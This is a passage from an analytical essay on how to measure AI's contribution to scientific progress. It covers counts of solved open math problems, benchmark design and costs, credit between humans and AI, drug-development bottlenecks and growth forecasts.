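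AI companies have the most detailed data. In September, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, began a tracking project for Google and Google DeepMind with 15 million Gemini interactions and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. In November, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. The next day, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, reported for OpenAI that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research use of ChatGPT. That fits the evidence that AI has increased the number of papers partly by making them easier to write. But usage logs cannot measure how much more scientists discover, and the logs come from companies that sell the AI. After the MIT case, it would be reasonable to ask these companies to let independent researchers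 check a sample, with users' privacy protected.

IFP, an American think tank, wants the Department of Energy to replace its 26 challenges with a handful that have measurable outcomes. One existing challenge nearly meets this standard: it aims to double the speed of nuclear reactor schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. Outsiders could check those results, but they would still need to estimate how much of any improvement came from AI. The department should record current schedules and costs before the programme changes them, so that there is a reliable baseline in 2035.

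## Counting problems solved and discoveries made

Instead of counting papers and citations, researchers can choose a list of open problems in advance, then record which ones are solved, when, and with how much human help. This method works best in mathematics because problems are stated exactly and a proof is either correct or not. AI also made its most surprising discoveries of 2026 in mathematics, many years earlier than most forecasters expected.

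### Lists of open problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, some with cash prizes. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the site listed 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

People solved many of the other 565, in some cases decades ago, so that number does not measure what AI has solved. Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions in the literature. Finding old solutions saves mathematicians from working on solved problems, but it adds no new mathematics.

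People can easily mistake an old solution for a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that an AI had solved Erdős problem 333 by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had learned to present problems to the model as easier than they were. A tally of solved problems would normally miss this small piece of human help.

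Partial answers also make it harder to count solved problems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine were formal statements covering only seven problems. The agent unambiguously settled four of the seven. Whether it solved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two remain open because the agent solved only some parts or a variant.

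The problems also vary greatly in importance. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five that were both difficult and significant. The best known is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjectured answer. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the proof to a top journal.

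Bloom and Epoch AI then built a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and hard, all open in August 2026. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other models solved none. The test's design addresses most of mathematician Terence Tao's complaints about company announcements, which usually leave out failures, cost and the amount of human guidance.

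The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI has a second list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board sorts them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", a result that the median mathematician would want to know about. A program checks each answer, so the list favours problems whose solution is an object, such as a matrix or a curve. Programs usually can't confirm that no such object exists, and Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If so, even a perfect AI might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50.

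The list of problems keeps changing. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture from 2019, but Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. One of the remaining problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major question in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December. A simple count of solved problems would give both solutions equal weight.

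The Millennium Prize Problems are all important, but there are only seven. Grigori Perelman solved the first in 2002–2003. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, were both solved in 2026. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with the internal model that also produced the results in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In late November, Yam News listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open. The count stayed at one for two decades and then tripled within a year, which shows that something has changed, but three solutions are too few to fit a trend.

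### Success rates depend on the problems

Companies also choose problems for themselves. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", which doesn't show how often the AI failed. The October release was more informative. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of those, or about 234, as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried.

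The research project First Proof (2026) tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved, with proofs of at most 12 pages, but not published. The AIs wrote their October answers in ordinary prose, and thirty experts graded them. The best system was ProofCouncil, software that organises repeated work by GPT-6 Astra. The table compares its results with those above.

| AI and test | Problems tried | Solved | Cost |
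|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 (2.5%) | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 (3%) | At most $300 per problem |
| GPT-6 Astra, same conjectures with extra attempts | 68 | 5 (7%) | Over $220,000 in total |
| OpenAI's internal model, October release | About 4,000 | 372, including partial results (9%) | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
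| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof | 10 | 7 (70%) | $36 in total |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof | 10 | 9 (90%) | $1,888 in total |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 70% on First Proof, whose problems had short solutions, and 3% on Bloom's list, where experts had failed for decades to solve most of the problems. Neither rate is the chance that GPT-6 Astra will solve a research problem in general. The average is misleading even within Bloom's list, because GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures.

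The cost of a discovery should include failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in the main test cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With the extra attempts, the figure rises to about $44,000. If each of OpenAI's failed attempts in October cost as much as a successful one, each published result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000, not $100 to $1,000. That is still much less than paying a mathematician for a year.

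Importance is harder to measure. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. This method can rank far more problems than an editorial board could, but it relies on models from some of the companies solving them. ProofAtlas also lists 243 of the 500 as open with special cases solved, so a tally needs to count partial and complete solutions separately.

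### Correctness and credit

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He worked with internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

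The computer check leaves no doubt that the proof is correct, even though no person could read its 17 million lines. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means, which is easy when the statement is short. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result about the same function, and its statement took only nine lines.

Most of the results in the October release were less certain. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. One of the most important results, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relied on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. A tally should therefore record both when each result was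 announced and when it was verified.

Alpöge and Claude share credit for the Riemann hypothesis, because Claude did more than a calculator would but did not work alone. Mowshowitz reported in November that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Epoch AI had already struggled with cases like this. In August it credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because one author said the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible to separate. A day later it provisionally credited AI with finding a long-sought matrix, although three people had worked on it with Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several older solutions. It suggests counting solutions with this label as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two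 categories, so relabelling can raise AI's total without any new discovery.

### A large result with a tiny gain

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The paper's method lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest paths between every pair of points in a network, the paper lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

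The practical gain is negligible. With a billion numbers, the 3SUM method needs

(10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

times fewer steps, a saving of less than 2% even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would take about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The result matters because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. Those arguments no longer work, and someone may now find much larger gains. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes a similar case for OpenAI's October results, which included an even smaller improvement to the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. He knows of no direct practical uses for them but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. An index that measured progress by the speed of algorithms would record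 almost nothing in either case.

Credit is complicated here too. Vassilevska Williams has explained that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that the two authors simplified and strengthened it, but the paper lists only the two people as authors.

### Discoveries in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody knew what the system did. It could lead to a useful tool or interest only a few specialists.

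Who made the discovery first is also unsettled. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

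Independent examiners could compare the Copenhagen conversations with the agents' logs. But even if the agents worked entirely alone, which would show real ability, they would have accelerated science less if the Copenhagen team had made the discovery first. Biologists would have gained only the time until that team published.

In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News.

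Whether 11% is good depends on what other methods achieve on the same targets, with the same definition of binding. GPT-6 contributes a great deal if the specialised models alone succeed 2% of the time, but very little if they succeed 10% of the time. The number of designs tested also matters. With 11 successes out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%, so the test could not distinguish GPT-6 from a method that succeeds 8% of the time. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine.

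### A scoring sheet

These cases suggest recording five things about each discovery. The table gives a scale for four of them. The fifth is cost, best stated in dollars and including failed attempts.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | No specialist wanted it | Worth a paper in a specialist journal | The wider field takes note | Scientists in other fields take note |
| Novelty | Someone had already found it | Routine use of a known method | Known methods combined unexpectedly | A new method or concept that others adopt |
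| Verification | Only the discoverers have checked it | Outside experts find it convincing | Outsiders have confirmed the main claim | A computer-checked proof, or several laboratories agree |
| AI's contribution | People supplied the main ideas | People and AI both supplied them | AI supplied them, for a problem people chose | AI also chose the problem |

The first case is Erdős's problem 1, one of GPT-6 Astra's extra successes, chosen because Epoch AI published the details. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The next table scores this result alongside the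 CRISPR-like system.

| | Disproof of Erdős's problem 1 | CRISPR-like enzyme system |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2: probably the oldest open Erdős problem | Unknown until someone finds its function |
| Novelty | 1 or 2: nobody had disproved it, but experts have yet to digest the argument | Disputed: 0 if the Copenhagen team found it first |
| Verification | 3: computer-checked proof | 1: a researcher familiar with the Copenhagen work recognises the finding |
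| AI's contribution | 2: Bloom chose the problem and nobody helped with the proof | 2 by Anthropic's account, lower if people guided the search |
| Cost | $405 and $1,384 for the two successes in four attempts | About 20,000 agent-hours, plus staff time |

The scores should stay separate because a total would hide important differences. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets 3 for importance and 3 for verification, but probably only 1 for AI's contribution. Problem 1 is less famous but is better evidence of what AI can do alone. If Mestre is right about the enzyme system, its novelty score falls, but we can be more confident that the system is real because two groups found it.

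Cost limits can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI left problem 1 out of GPT-6 Astra's official score because even the cheaper solution exceeded the limit by $105.

### Testing originality

All the lists above test whether AI can answer questions that people have already asked. Hassabis's "Einstein test" is meant to measure a rarer ability. A model trained only on physics up to about 1911 would have to find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

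The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year, Einstein had already published special relativity, proposed that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. A model that passed would have finished a change of framework that Einstein had begun, whereas a model with a 1904 cut-off would also have to begin it.

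The test is also hard to run fairly. The world had produced far less text by 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean the model was weak in general. A modern preface to an old book could reveal the answer, and so could a physicist who asked the model to think about curved space. If the model proposed 1,000 theories and one resembled general relativity, people who already knew the answer could pick it out, but nobody in 1911 could have. A fair test would require the model to choose its own best theory. It would also cover many discoveries, since one is a very small sample.

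First Proof applies the same principle to current mathematics by using results that no model could have had access to. CUSP (Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress) applies it to science in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built CUSP from 4,760 advances that appeared in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026, and asked six models about them.

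GPT-5.4, the strongest model overall, chose the right approach to a scientific problem from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Its own proposals for solving the problems scored 5 out of 10, and only 3.3 for how well they matched what scientists did. It also predicted that advances would come an average of 9.5 months later than they did.

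Wu and colleagues conclude that models understand existing science much better than they predict new science. The gap is probably real, but some of the results have other explanations. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even for advances published before its training ended, which it might have read about. Many of the "no" questions alter a detail of a real finding, and a good scientist might struggle with them too. One, for example, asks about a painkiller that does *not* prolong the effects of opioids, when the real one does.

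The date questions are biased towards early guesses because they only cover advances that happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances look equally promising and three arrive within a year. A forecaster who sensibly expected most of the ten to take longer will look too pessimistic about those three, and the test leaves out the other seven. Llama 3.3 had the best date score despite being the worst at choosing approaches.

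A model that proposed a better method than the one scientists used would score badly on CUSP, so a low score doesn't necessarily show a lack of originality. CUSP therefore tests judgement about where science is going, which a research director needs, more than the ability to take science in a new direction. The models it tested are older than GPT-6 and the Claude models that made the discoveries of late 2026.

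### Whether AI only solves problems that people pose

Toby Ord objected to Patel that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. The 2026 record mostly supports him. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Erdős problems and the assumption about 3SUM. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive mathematical results had applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Adamczewski and Bloom add that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Jedlička considers AI a significant participant in research but still describes people as setting its objectives.

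But applying a known technique and having a new idea are not clearly distinct, and much respected human mathematics adapts known techniques to new problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The unit distance proof also used ideas from a distant field. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

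The 3SUM result went further, since it removed an assumption that a whole area of computer science had relied on. The AI was answering a question people had already asked, but Einstein was also working on known puzzles. If solving a known puzzle can never count as changing a framework, the claim about AI is true by definition.

A testable version of the claim is that no AI will introduce a concept or question that researchers then organise their own work around. Someone could choose 100 papers by AI now and count, in 2028, how many later papers use a definition or pursue a question that first appeared in one of them. The same count for 100 papers by people on similar problems would give a baseline, which is probably low because very few mathematicians ever change how their field thinks. AI's first historically important proof came out only in May 2026, so the lack of a new framework by December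 is weak evidence that AI can't produce one.

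## Working out whether faster research tasks mean faster science

AI should speed up mathematics more than most fields, because a proof requires little besides thought. In other sciences, people also have to grow cells, build equipment or wait to see whether patients recover. AI that makes the thinking ten times faster may barely change how long their projects take.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of a project *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

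overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole project when only part of it gets faster. If AI does 60% of the work 10 times as fast, the project goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, because the other 40% would still take as long as before.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Highest possible speedup |
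|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The share of a project taken up by the faster tasks has to be measured in calendar time, not working hours. A biologist might spend 60% of the working week reading, writing and analysing data, while most of the project's calendar time goes to waiting for mice to age. This is one reason surveys of hours saved are a poor guide to how much sooner a discovery will come.

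The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that the project still needs all the same steps. If a simulation predicts toxicity well enough to replace an animal study, AI has eliminated time that the formula treated as fixed. Choosing better experiments can also remove steps. Suppose a laboratory would normally need to run ten one-year experiments in sequence to get one that worked. Instant data analysis would save very little time, but AI that chose experiments well enough to succeed on the fifth would save five years.

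Laboratories also run many projects at once. If AI doubles the share that succeed, laboratories produce twice as many results even though no project finishes sooner. But if AI suggests ten times as many materials and a laboratory can test no more than before, most of the suggestions will wait to be tested.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period starts only once powerful AI exists, so slow progress in medicine today doesn't count against his prediction. His definition of powerful AI includes the ability to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. By the bottleneck formula, this tenfold speedup in progress requires AI to accelerate or remove at least 90% of the work.

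He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because a few researchers make many of them and because they are often made later than they could have been. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so AI could work on them in parallel.

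The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does by comparing it with sequenced virus genomes, which they didn't have in the 1980s. Hindsight also makes a discovery look easier than it was.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the broader claim that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI contributes as much research effort as people do. Its model allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. That pace would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. This still easily exceeds the requirement when the paper raises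 it to 10,000-fold to allow for shortages of experiments and equipment.

That allowance is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for the missing experiments. If a fifth of the work can't go any faster, the overall speedup stays below fivefold however many AI researchers there are. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how far thought can replace experiments than on the size of the AI workforce.

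MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research labour designing the most useful experiments, and could reuse old data or run simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could see a century's worth. Their claim is therefore easier to fulfil than Amodei's but harder to test, since someone would have to decide how to weigh progress in mathematics against progress in medicine.

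### Experiments, trials and factories

Amodei accepts that cell experiments can take weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years. He expects AI to run many of them in parallel and to invent faster substitutes. For ageing, he hopes for a biomarker, a measurement that would quickly show whether a treatment is slowing the process. But researchers would first have to check that the biomarker predicts how long people live, which could take decades.

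He argues that most of the delay in clinical trials comes from having to test drugs that barely work. Statistics supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Enrolling a quarter as many at the same rate would take about four months. But the time needed to follow each patient stays the same, and a trial still needs many patients to detect rare side effects.

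Amodei's example of a fast approval, the mRNA vaccines for COVID, took nine months, but it is an unusually favourable case. So many people were catching the disease that trials could quickly compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease would have neither advantage.

Regulators could remove some of the remaining delay. Amodei thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year. His forecast is partly political, because AI can draft an application in minutes but governments still decide how much risk to accept.

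Manufacturing comes later still. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design robots and direct the people who build the first ones, until robots can build more robots and factories. They expect this to start fairly gradually, so useful products could lag well behind the ideas for them.

A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no argument for AI stopping near the level of the best humans. Amodei answers that smarter AI will eventually run into limits unrelated to intelligence. The bottleneck formula supports this answer as long as the slow steps are fixed. A much smarter AI would matter most if it found ways to avoid those steps.

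### Drug development as a test case

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein they think affects a disease. They design a molecule to act on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then begin trials in people. The table combines the usual discovery time from *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* with figures for the trial phases from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

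| Stage | Purpose | Usual time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Find something worth testing in people | 4 to 5 years | |
| Phase I | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase II | Look for benefits in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase III | Confirm benefits and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

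The trials themselves should take less than seven years, but IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) found that clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, attributes this partly to gaps between trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Some of the time that seems fixed is therefore spent waiting for decisions and staff, and AI might well shorten that wait.

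The best-documented case of faster discovery is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule, and took about 18 months. If discovery usually takes 4.5 years and clinical development 10, *f* is 0.31 and *s* is 3. The overall speedup is

1 / (0.69 + 0.31/3) = 1.26

so the drug would take 11.5 years instead of 14.5. Instant discovery would raise the speedup only to 1.45.

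AI could help more by reducing failures. At the FDA's rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through Phase III. Raising the Phase I success rate to 88% would increase that number to 8. Doubling the Phase II rate would increase it to 13, which is about twice as many useful drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

### How AI-designed drugs are doing

So far AI seems to help drugs pass Phase I trials but not Phase II, where improvement matters more. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88%) had succeeded in Phase I by the end of 2023, against historical rates of 40% to 65%. In Phase II the success rate was about 40%, which most sources consider ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29%, but reports only 10 completed trials.

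These samples are so small that the success rates could be misleading. With 21 successes out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which just includes the FDA's usual 70%. If the Phase II figure means four successes out of ten, the range is 12% to 74%, so AI could have either halved or doubled the success rate.

*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a better comparison, in which IQVIA set small companies' AI-enabled drugs against other drugs from companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the other drugs. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse. The sample is still small, and success rates across the whole industry have not changed.

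*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body handles it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so an excellent AI-designed molecule will fail there if it acts on the wrong target. Part of the Phase I advantage may also come from easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

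AI has had mixed results in choosing drug targets. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI to treat the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. Rentosertib has done better. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports that in a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. A Phase III trial of the drug with 320 patients began dosing in September 2026 and will follow patients for a year.

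No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of AIAIAI.FYI's last check, on 18 November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. Approval would be weak evidence that AI can discover drugs. The developers began around 2016, mainly with physics-based simulations, and chose a target another company was already working on. They made a better molecule for it, which is valuable but doesn't address the main cause of failure in Phase II. The decision will also come about 11 years after they started.

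We can also learn little about current AI from approvals. The essay *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* explains that once a drug is in trials, a company can change the dose, the patients or the trial design, but not the drug's basic chemistry. Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If clinical development keeps taking ten years, most drugs designed with the models of late 2026 will not reach patients until the second half of the 2030s. The poor Phase II record so far is therefore only weak evidence about what those models can do.

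The LEAP panel expects AI to improve health, but far more slowly than Amodei does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought rapid AI progress by 2030 would raise American life expectancy from 79 to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress were slow. Life expectancy rose by 13 years between 1946 and 2023, so a gain of 16 years over the next 77 would be about 1.2 times as fast. Amodei's compressed century includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150. These forecasts are far enough apart that even a rough measurement in the 2040s should show which is closer.

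The panel's median expert also expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid AI progress and 1.65 million with slow progress, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. But many panellists doubted that new treatments would be the main reason for a fall in deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems prevent patients from getting existing treatments. Deaths could therefore fall even if science doesn't speed up, or stay high if it does.

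### Economic growth

Economic growth is the slowest measure because a discovery first has to become a product, and then enough people have to use it to affect the whole economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

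Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were rapid, in a scenario much like LEAP's. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and possible infrastructure shortages as reasons for their cautious forecasts in general. The LEAP experts' forecast of 5% for advanced economies under rapid progress is higher, but also far from a tenfold speedup.

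The experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, so a high score on another benchmark would do little to settle their disagreement. Evidence about the steps between a finished research task and a useful product would help more.

Small changes in growth are also hard to detect. Suppose growth averages 2% without AI and usually varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. To be reasonably confident that the average has risen by *d* points, an economist needs roughly

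years = (2 × 1.5 / *d*)²

A rise in economic growth to 2.5% would take 36 years to confirm, and a rise to 3.5% would take four. Only very fast growth could be confirmed at once. Even then, some of the growth could come from building data centres, which adds to output whether or not they lead to discoveries. Conversely, a cure for a disease of old age could save millions of lives with little effect on growth.

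### A measurement plan

A good test combines measures that respond at different speeds and specifies in advance which results would count for or against acceleration. The table does this for medicine. Its thresholds are illustrative and can be replaced, but only before the results arrive. A result between the two thresholds would not count as evidence either way.

| Measure and deadline | Starting point | Counts for acceleration | Counts against |
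|---|---|---|---|
| Early (2028): median time to choose a target and design a molecule | 4 to 5 years | Under 2 years | Over 4 years |
| Middle (2032): Phase II success of AI-enabled drugs compared with similar drugs | About equal | At least 15 points higher | Less than 5 points higher |
| Late (2036): new drugs launched worldwide per year | 79 in 2025 | Over 160 | Under 100 |
| Late (2036): average US growth over five years | About 2% | Over 3.5% | Under 2.5% |

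Companies should register every project before its first trial and state whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule or selected the patients. Otherwise they could wait for the results and label only the successes "AI-discovered". They should also record when each step starts and ends, so that researchers can measure *f* instead of guessing it.

Giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams first would create the best comparison group. Failing that, researchers could match companies by type and size, as IQVIA did, and should also match drugs by how well scientists understand the target. Either comparison may soon become impossible, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. Researchers would then need to compare the late measures with a forecast. The IQVIA Institute has already made a suitable one, which predicts 70 to 80 drug launches a year over the next five years, based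 on drugs in late-stage trials and past success rates.

Far too few AI-developed drugs have finished Phase II to show whether AI raises the success rate at that stage. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take about 160 drugs in each group, or about 40 if AI doubled the rate to 60%. A forecaster should therefore not read much into the next five or ten results, good or bad.

If discovery gets much faster by 2028 but Phase II results don't improve, AI will have sped up research tasks without doing much for medicine. If discovery doesn't get faster either, forecasts of compressed progress should move much later, because discovery should be the easiest stage for AI to speed up. The number of drugs launched is a cruder measure, since it counts a cure and a slightly better pill equally. Only 30 of the 79 drugs launched in 2025 were the first of their kind, so it would help to track those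 separately.

Passing all four thresholds would still leave progress far short of a compressed century. That would require ten times the current rate, or nearly 800 new drugs a year, unless each one did much more good than today's drugs do. Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so testing his prediction requires recording that date, using a definition of powerful AI agreed beforehand.
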